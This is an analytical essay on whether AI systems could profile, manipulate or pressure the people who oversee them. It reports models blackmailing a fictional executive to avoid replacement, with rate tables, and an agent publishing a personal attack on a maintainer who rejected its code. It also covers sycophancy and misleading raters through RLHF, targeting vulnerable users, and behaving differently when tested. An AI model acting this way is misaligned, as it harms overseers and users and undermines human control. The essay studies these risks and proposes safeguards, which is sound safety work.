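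Much of the remaining difference probably arises because a correct personal detail, which strangers usually wouldn't know, supports a phishing email's false claim about who is asking. Suppose an employee thinks an unexpected request is equally likely to come from a colleague or an impostor. If 80% of colleagues would mention the right project, but only 5% of impostors could, then a request that mentions it is 94% likely to be genuine. The employee would be reasonable to trust this request much more than one without the detail.

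Personal details about the reader usually change only the wording of an argument about a policy or a model's safety. The reader's job, for example, is not evidence that a flood budget is too high or that a model is safe. Mentioning it might hold her attention or make an explanation easier to follow, but a careful reader has no reason to give the conclusion more weight. The stock-ranking experiment is an exception because an investor's circumstances affect which investment suits them.

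Details should also become less convincing as models make them easier to find. If impostors can mention the right project as often as colleagues do, the chance that a request mentioning it is genuine stays at 50%. An employee who still treats the detail as proof will approve as many impostors' requests as genuine ones. People learned to trust such details when looking them up took effort, and their habits may be slow to change.

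The time people spend on a decision probably matters too. Participants in the persuasion experiments spent several minutes on a subject before giving their opinion, so they had more chance to weigh the arguments than someone who takes a second to open a link. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and none varied how long people had to respond to the same tailored message. The investors also had time to think, and tailoring still changed their rankings.

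The baselines also explain some of the gap. Personalised phishing emails outperformed reworded spam by far more than they outperformed the better generic emails used in Braunschweig. Persuasion researchers have often compared tailored arguments with strong untailored arguments from a capable model, which leaves less for tailoring to add.

### Approval clicks and release reviews

A routine approval resembles the phishing experiments more closely, so tailoring could make a noticeable difference. The agent doesn't need to pretend to be someone else, but it can give a false reason for its request, and correctly mentioning a colleague or a deadline makes that reason plausible. The employee is judging whether the request makes sense, so they treat the detail as evidence, and few people will check it if they have forty more requests to get through.

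A release review is more like the persuasion experiments, because the reviewer knows who wrote the summary and has time to check it. Mentioning her interests or imitating her writing style would probably do little to persuade her, and could put her off. A model with no profile of her could still do a lot of damage by filling the summary with one-sided or inaccurate evidence.

None of these experiments gave a model a professional's past decisions, with written reasons, and let it choose which evidence to show that person. The closest is the work by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which the models could choose their facts and personalisation still added little. But the participants were members of the public discussing politics, and the models had no information about how those people had judged similar questions before. An effect well above 0.43 points is quite possible for a reviewer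 who has a long public record and is deciding a close case.

A release review also contains many small decisions. An agent might ask the reviewer whether it can exclude twelve runs that it says failed because a server crashed, and add that a colleague she trusts has already looked at them. She may treat the request as routine and agree within seconds. If the crash explanation is false, the evidence she later studies carefully will be missing those failures.

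## Experiments on models that adapt to their evaluators

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. An AI system dealing with its overseers would usually have no such instruction, so the risk depends partly on whether ordinary training teaches evaluator modelling, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it infers about the person or program judging it. There is good evidence that models adapt to what raters in general reward, and simulations suggest that they can learn to treat certain kinds of people differently. There is almost no evidence on whether they adapt to one particular evaluator.

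### How approval turns into habit

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how developers usually train a model on human approval.

1. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and scores new answers accordingly.
4. Training makes the original model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

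This procedure does not distinguish a rater's good judgment from her mistakes. If raters tend to prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it, the reward model will score agreement higher, and the original model will learn to agree.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify a small bias. Suppose a model agrees with users' errors 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In an idealised version of RLHF, gentle training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5, so it agrees 27% of the time. Training five times as strong multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, raising agreement to 65%. If raters had instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same strong training would have cut agreement to 3%.

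Raters' preferences therefore determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. To see which is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses averaged a higher score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

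On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior.

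The release decision is at least as relevant here as the training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, largely because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Users' approval had shaped the model and then helped get it released, so the model affected the release decision without having a profile of anyone at OpenAI.

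Sycophancy can also make a model useless for catching an overseer's errors. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told the models their answers were wrong. Depending on the model, they gave up a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. These figures are only a rough guide, because the reversals imply that average accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.

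### Convincing raters without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training barely changed correctness, but people approved more of the outputs and missed more of the errors.

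| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while some of the best evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but that evidence now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage text. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the model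 can improve its score only by sounding better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or the training with the other reward model, and they only looked at the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They still think training on approval can plausibly teach models to mislead people, but they think this experiment provides little evidence about how often that happens in practice.

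The original researchers replied that the limits were realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. That fairly describes many raters, and employees who approve an agent's work without opening the files. The experiment is therefore a better guide to judges who can't see the evidence than to training in general. A reviewer with the full test results and time to read them can judge the work much better.

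Other work suggests the problem isn't limited to this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating. On one test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, and true but misleading statements.

### Harmful behaviour towards a few users

A model can please the average rater without knowing who is judging it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could also teach a model to treat people differently according to what each person rewards.

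One study repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was already safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

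Only 20 of every 1,000 users rewarded encouragement, so a model that encouraged everyone would have got far worse ratings. Encouragement improves a model's ratings only if the model can identify those 20. The sender in the earlier example of the lenient and strict overseers gains from a profile for the same reason.

This selective behaviour is hard to detect. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained nothing that marked a user as one of the 2%. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data.

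The simulation probably made targeting easier than it would be with real people. A language model wrote the users' backgrounds, and the researchers told it to imply that the minority were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the rest were independent. The ratings came from the same small model that the researchers were training. Real users are less consistent, and few announce their weaknesses. The researchers did not run the experiment on people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

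However, Williams and colleagues got similar results when the backgrounds didn't describe the minority as gullible. The model apparently needed only a cue that reliably correlated with the ratings. An overseer's name is a very reliable cue. If the training data linked names to approvals, a model might learn to use them in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Ordinary rating work doesn't provide such cues. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. The main exception is raters who talk to the model themselves and reveal something about who they are. Employees who approve an agent's requests are more like these raters. The agent may have their names and their messages from the same week, and a company could use each approval or refusal as a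 clear training signal.

### What models infer about the person they are talking to

A model can treat people differently only if it registers some difference between them. Researchers look for evidence of such differences in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a trait, such as the user's age, from those numbers.

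The best-known probes, published by Chen and co-authors in 2024, predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model's activations with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a baseline using only the text of the conversations did about as well, scoring 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given trait, and the wording revealed the trait. The probes may have detected the wording, so their accuracy can't establish whether the model had formed a view of the user.

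Experiments that control the wording are more convincing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 conversations built from templates to vary what users said about themselves separately from the stereotypes their interests matched. All three small models tested inferred demographic traits from food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Sometimes the inference overrode what the user had said, so a man who introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design could be represented as a woman. Adjusting the activations towards the user's stated identity could correct this.

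Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, changed what a model believed about its user. They compressed the activations from each conversation into 128 numbers that could reproduce the model's answers to questions about the user, then edited those numbers and put them back. In one Llama model, this switched the targeted belief 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits weren't very precise, since beliefs about other traits also changed 37% of the time on average.

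When Holmov and colleagues edited what a model inferred about the user's intentions, it became more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request. A safety tester might therefore get different results depending on whether the model takes her for an attacker or a researcher, even if it does not know who she is. Holmov and colleagues also cite a finding by Zhong and co-authors that leading models change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention doing so. If that is right, reading a model's explanations would be a poor way to find out whether it is using a profile.

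A model's internal representation of a user can also be a poor profile of that person. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gave a model written descriptions of people who had reviewed works in genres such as romance and crime. Editing a description moved the model's representation of that person in a consistent direction. But a probe using these representations identified people's favourite genre only 44.9% of the time, less often than always guessing the most common genre, which would have been right 53% of the time.

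These experiments examine broad traits and intentions. In the studies of digital twins, demographics did little to predict individual decisions, so a model that infers a reviewer's age and education can predict little about how she will vote. Her standards of evidence would be much more useful. Holmov and colleagues came closest to studying such standards, since the traits they examined included whether users seemed to be seeking the truth and how much they trusted AI. But these traits are still too broad to show what a particular reviewer accepts as proof.

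### Recognising a test and recognising the tester

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Developers publish system cards to describe how they tested new models, and recent cards, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), document evaluation awareness.

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They sent 17 models harmful requests disguised as role-play and counted the safe responses. DeepSeek-V3 responded safely 55% of the time by default and 100% of the time when its instructions described a formal evaluation, although they included no request to be safer. Recognising a test evidently doesn't always lead to safe behaviour, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned being tested in 80% of its responses under the same instructions but responded safely only 34% of the time.

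A memory of earlier tests had a large effect on some models. Mistral Large responded safely 6% of the time without this memory and 92% of the time when it could see its last five test conversations. It also mentioned being tested much more often. When the researchers added a false statement that no test was taking place, it almost stopped mentioning tests but still responded safely 72% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with recognising a test. A model that can see its recent refusals may simply keep refusing.

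None of this requires knowledge of the evaluator. The instructions described the evaluation's topic, scoring and possible consequences, and the models would presumably have behaved the same way whoever ran it. Wang and colleagues make the broader claim that models can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Even that doesn't imply that models learn about individuals, since the evaluator in training often isn't a person.

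No published experiment seems to have tested models for knowledge of individual evaluators by swapping real evaluators, with their real records, and keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from the simulated therapy users, the experiments on inferred traits and the finding by Zhong and co-authors. Models have used damaging personal information in simulated shutdown tests, but the researchers supplied that information.

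The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked for it. A laboratory could run a basic version of the experiment cheaply. It could give a model a set of test results and two reviewers' past verdicts, ask it to summarise the results for each reviewer, then swap the reviewers' names and check whether the emphasis or the choice of failures mentioned changed to match the reviewer. The results should include some serious flaws, so that the laboratory could distinguish a summary that explains them in terms the reviewer understands from one that hides them where the reviewer won't look.

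### How a rater's habits get into a model without her name

A model can adapt to the habits of the people who judge it without learning anything about who they are. In a pilot study for a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed every test that the human judges wrote. The model had never seen those judges or their tests, but its reward copied how people like them tend to check code.

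Some of what raters pass on isn't a stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also found that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal lost half its strength, while the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. A company could therefore train on many bad judgments without seeing a problem in its standard checks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale.

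Random inconsistency mostly averages out over many raters, but shared habits don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could create one such habit, if raters under constant strain reward a kind of reassurance that they wouldn't choose when rested. The paper proposes an audit to test this but has no results yet.

One rater's habits can also have a large effect if she judges most answers of a certain kind. Suppose 50 raters share the work equally. One of them prefers the more confident of two answers 90% of the time, and the others have no preference. With the harder training from the earlier example, confident answers would rise only from 20% to about 23% of the total. But if she alone grades the chemistry answers, nearly all of the model's chemistry answers would become confident, and the model could learn this from the topic without knowing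 her name.

Often only a few people can judge specialist safety work. If a company trained its agents on the approvals of its one biosecurity reviewer, the agents could learn which problems she tends to miss, even if the company had removed her name from every record.

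## Models that used personal information against a decision-maker

A model that knows something damaging about an overseer can threaten to reveal it, so it may not need to predict her decision or persuade her. In June 2025, Anthropic published the results of simulated tests of 16 leading models. In the main scenario, 15 of the models blackmailed a fictional executive in at least some runs.

In that scenario, the model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. It could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. The emails showed that a new executive planned to replace the model later that day, and that he was having an affair. Although nobody had instructed them to blackmail anyone, models often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

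Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each of several versions of the scenario. In one, the model had an instruction to promote American interests, and the company was replacing it with a system that had different goals. In another, the model had no such instruction, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate, replacement only |
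|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

Every model had access to the same secret, so the differences in behavior came from the models and their instructions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in most runs with a goal conflict but in almost none without one. When Anthropic also removed the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed the executive. The emails about the affair were still there, but the models no longer had anything to demand.

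Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced the behavior, but the model still did it in 37% of runs.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in real deployments. That is possible, but the model itself decided which runs to call real, and whatever inclined it to blackmail in a given run may also have inclined it to call the situation real. Raising the possibility of a test also seems to have prevented most of the blackmail, since the published figures imply an overall rate of between 16% and 30%, compared with at least 86% without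 the question.

### A scenario with few other options

The main objection to these results is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the honest alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. The important facts were close together, so the affair may have looked like something the model was supposed to use.

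Anthropic acknowledges all this, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The 96% rate shows that a model with ordinary safety training would blackmail someone when it saw no other way to reach its goal, but for these reasons it can't be used to estimate how often a working agent would do so. The ranking of models is also unreliable, because a scenario tuned on GPT-4o might have produced much higher rates for GPT-4o.

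The rates count threats, so they measure how willing the models were to use leverage. They don't show how often it would have worked, because nobody had to decide whether to give in to a threat.

### From 96% to zero

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, describes some of the training experiments behind the change.

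The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining temptations like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to 3%. Training on examples of a model advising users who faced ethical dilemmas worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though these examples looked very different from the tests.

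The 22% and 96% figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models and tests. The 22% is Claude Sonnet 4's average over three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The 96% is Claude Opus 4's score on a single blackmail scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79%. So no experiment cut blackmail from 96% to 3%. The scores of zero are a separate result, for released models whose training had changed in many ways.

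A blackmail rate near zero can also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was close to zero, had trained on invented scenarios much like the tests, as had Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet's training, although the two models would have seemed about equally safe from their blackmail scores alone.

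Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first of the consecutive models that scored zero, but Anthropic declined to report its full results for an expanded set of these scenarios. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation, according to a passage from the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

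Some models seem to suspect they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into text. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and did not mention a test, the translations included remarks such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method sometimes invents details, so a single remark is weak evidence. However, similar suspicions appeared far more often in translations from other tests than in those from ordinary conversations.

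Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure how much recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, by suppressing its internal signs that a scenario was artificial. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions. But it never exceeded the levels of Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and was usually lower. Recognising tests therefore explains only part of the model's improvement.

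Models from other companies have improved on the published scenarios too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. It suggests that developers' training has caught up with these long-public scenarios, and that a real test would need harder and less familiar ones. Only 24 of the runs involved blackmail, and in at least half of those the output stopped before the model had clearly refused. Even if these models resorted to blackmail in one run out of ten, a set of 24 runs would contain no blackmail about 8% of the time.

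The improvement in Claude models is probably real. The advice examples did not resemble the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished its initial training before Anthropic published the scenario, so that training could not have included the published version. But the old scenario can no longer show how much of the problem remains. A better test would hide a different kind of secret among ordinary work and give the model honest ways to object. Anthropic says its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

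### An attack on a volunteer who rejected an agent's code

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh was the agent's overseer in the narrow sense that he could approve or refuse its work.

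Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an AI agent used information about him in a public attack after its code was rejected. The agent went through his contributions to the project and accused him of hypocrisy. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also searched the wider internet for his personal information, used what it found to argue that he was better than this, and presented invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the attack in the discussion of the rejected code.

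In its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that it had found more than seven speed improvements by Shambaugh that the project had accepted. One of them made some code 25% faster, and the agent claimed a 36% improvement for its own change. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It planned to watch whether he responds or "doubles down", and perhaps to appeal to the other maintainers.

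The attack did not get the code accepted. Matplotlib required every code submission to involve a human who understood the change, and the maintainers had reserved this task for new programmers to learn from. They later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so Shambaugh says they would not have merged the change anyway. The agent apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

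Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. This is one person's impression of a self-selected group, but it suggests that an agent can damage an overseer's reputation even when it fails to change the decision. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

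### How autonomous the agent was

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Its operator later came forward anonymously and, in an account that Shambaugh published, described the project as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. The operator mostly sent the agent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported negative feedback on its post, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

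The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to be an asshole, not to leak private information, and not to stand down if the agent was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

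Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. He found that the agent had worked on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in, which supports the idea that software wrote it. But the operator could have sent a short instruction at any point without leaving a trace in the GitHub records. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted how easily a person could have prompted it. The operator's account cannot be verified, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

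Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted on its own, since either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is fair for someone worried about harassment, but the distinction matters more for judging whether AI systems will use personal information against their overseers on their own initiative. If the operator ordered the attack, the case is evidence of what people will do with agents, and only weak evidence of what agents will do unprompted. Even if Shambaugh's odds are right, the file had primed the agent to be combative, much as the instruction to promote American interests made most of the models in Anthropic's tests more likely to resort to blackmail.

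### Leverage and prediction

Leverage is the power to harm someone if they make a particular decision. A forecast can help a model choose what to say, but leverage can work even if the model does not understand the person's reasoning at all.

The blackmail scenario required very little prediction. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 inferred the executive's affair from two short emails about a tie. It then had to assume only that a married man would want to keep his affair hidden, and the same threat would presumably have worked on almost any executive with that secret. Ten years of his messages about budgets and staffing would have given the model a much fuller profile of him, but nothing to threaten him with.

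A threat also doesn't need to change the executive's beliefs. Suppose he values going ahead with the replacement at 10 units and avoiding exposure at 100. He is better off giving in if refusing would raise the chance of exposure by more than 10 percentage points, even if he remains certain that the replacement is right. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the model had to change people's opinions, and personal information did little to help it do so.

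A threat is easier to counter than a summary tailored to the decision-maker, because the victim knows about the threat and has it in writing. He can report it, ask someone else to take over the decision, or shut the model down at once. Shutting it down ends the danger unless the model has already arranged for the secret to come out. In the early demonstration, Claude noted in its list of options that blackmail might backfire and would leave evidence.

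Most people also have nothing that would give an agent leverage over them, so experiments that average over many people can easily miss the leverage it has over a few. Suppose 2% of employees have something in their work email that they would do almost anything to hide. An agent that depends on one randomly chosen reviewer would usually find no such secret. If its requests could go to any of 100 employees, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had such a secret. Limiting the email and files an agent can read would make these secrets harder to find.

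Shambaugh's case involved weaker pressure. The agent had no secret to reveal, so it used his public record to attack his reputation. It was also bad at predicting him. It had studied his contributions but mistook a rule about newcomers and human involvement for personal insecurity, and its plan to wait and see how he responded suggests that it had no firm forecast. A better profile might have shown that he was a poor target, since he knew that an AI agent had written the attack, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had time to publish a detailed reply.

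Prediction and leverage could therefore be more dangerous together than separately. Shambaugh believes that the same kind of attack would work today against the right person, and a model with good profiles of several overseers could look for that person. The model might not even need a true secret, since Shambaugh points out that some people would pay to stop a false accusation. If its profile of an overseer included whom they most feared disappointing, the model could threaten to send the accusation to that person.

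## Whether information about overseers can be withheld from a model

A model can't build a profile of an overseer, or threaten to reveal her secrets, without information about her. It can get this from five sources: training text, live web search, memory of earlier conversations, workplace files and messages, and records of her past verdicts. Companies control some of these sources far better than others, and blocking one achieves little if the model can get the same fact from another.

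### Training text

Leading models already retain a lot of information about people who publish. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Without web search or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, so it must have learned about these people from other text. Many AI evaluators presumably come from the same research community, so this is unusually direct evidence of what a model may have learned about them.

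Phishing researchers sometimes advise people to publish less about themselves, and an evaluator can delete her old posts. But as Desai and colleagues point out, deletion doesn't change models that have already trained on the text. Only the developer can keep the text out of the next model, by filtering the data before training.

Filtering training data can remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents on topics relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed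 knowledge. They also resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models by filtering individual tokens out of the training data. This did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

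Neither experiment removed facts about people. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on precise knowledge from a small share of documents. In that respect, facts about people should be easier to filter, because most evaluators appear in far fewer documents than virology does. But a filter that looks for a name will miss posts under a username, and it will remove text about strangers who share the name. The developer also has to list the overseers before training starts, when it may not have hired some of them yet.

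How much filtering harms a model depends partly on how much text is removed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, benefit even from text that developers would normally discard as low quality. A few hundred people account for a tiny share of the web, so the main problem with removing text by or about them is the loss of their research. Evaluators write much of the research on how to test AI systems, and a model that had read none of it would be worse at safety work. Filtering out personal details while keeping the research would do much less harm.

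Models can memorize contact details that appear in their training text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training text of Pythia-6.9b and gave the model the words that came before each one. It completed 13.6% of them exactly, while the smallest model in the same family completed 2.7%. An email address is of little use for predicting someone's decisions, but it would help an agent trying to contact that person outside the usual channels.

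The main weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. They see this as an advantage for a model that only its developer runs, because the developer could supply sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. Similarly, a company could give a filtered model facts about a reviewer only for tasks that need them, but filtering achieves very little if the model can read the reviewer's email anyway.

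### Removing facts after training

A developer that wants to protect an evaluator hired after training can try unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model to remove certain knowledge. This is much less reliable than filtering. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. One attack it describes recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material. Further training on related but harmless data can also bring knowledge back, even if that data doesn't contain the forgotten facts.

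*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) measured how quickly unlearned information returns when a model is trained further. Most unlearning methods initially cut the model's accuracy on the forgotten material to below 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. After one round of training on similar but different data, accuracy under most methods exceeded 45%, and after five rounds it was around 50%. The paper's own method kept accuracy below 40% throughout.

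Facts about people may be just as hard to remove. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning with a standard set of questions about invented authors. When the researchers trained the models on the forgotten facts again, those treated with older methods quickly relearned them. Models treated with the new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as models retrained without the facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of these failures. If so, an ordinary update containing similarly structured sentences might undo some of the unlearning, and developers update their models often.

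Most unlearning methods also need examples of what the model should forget. A developer that wanted a model to forget a reviewer would have to collect facts about her in one place, which would create the kind of profile the developer was trying to avoid.

### Web search

The company that runs an agent can switch off web search, block queries that contain employees' names, or remove pages about employees from the results. Switching off search would make many agents much less useful. Blocking names would make them only slightly less useful, though an agent would have trouble finding a paper by an employee, and it might infer from a blocked query that the name matters.

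Search helps most with people the model doesn't already know. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked models to identify each person. With search, the best models succeeded 47–48% of the time. Without search, three models with downloadable weights still identified 15–28% of the people.

Wen and Li examined the successful searches by two of these models. Without search, the models still got the name right in about 80% of the cases where they had searched for a name they already had in mind, but in only 18% to 25% of the cases where they had found the name in the search results. Blocking search would therefore protect a little-known employee more than a prominent researcher.

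Telling a model not to identify people does not always keep it from finding their names. On a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had previously identified, a privacy instruction cut the average success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the runs where the model withheld the name, its search results had already contained it. Withholding the name may be enough to protect an interviewee from exposure, but it is not enough for an overseer, because the risk comes from what the model knows when it writes to her, whether or not it mentions her name.

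### Memory of past conversations

The company, and often the user, can switch off an agent's memory, shorten it, or divide it by project so that what the agent learns about a person in one job doesn't carry over to the next. People would then have to repeat their preferences.

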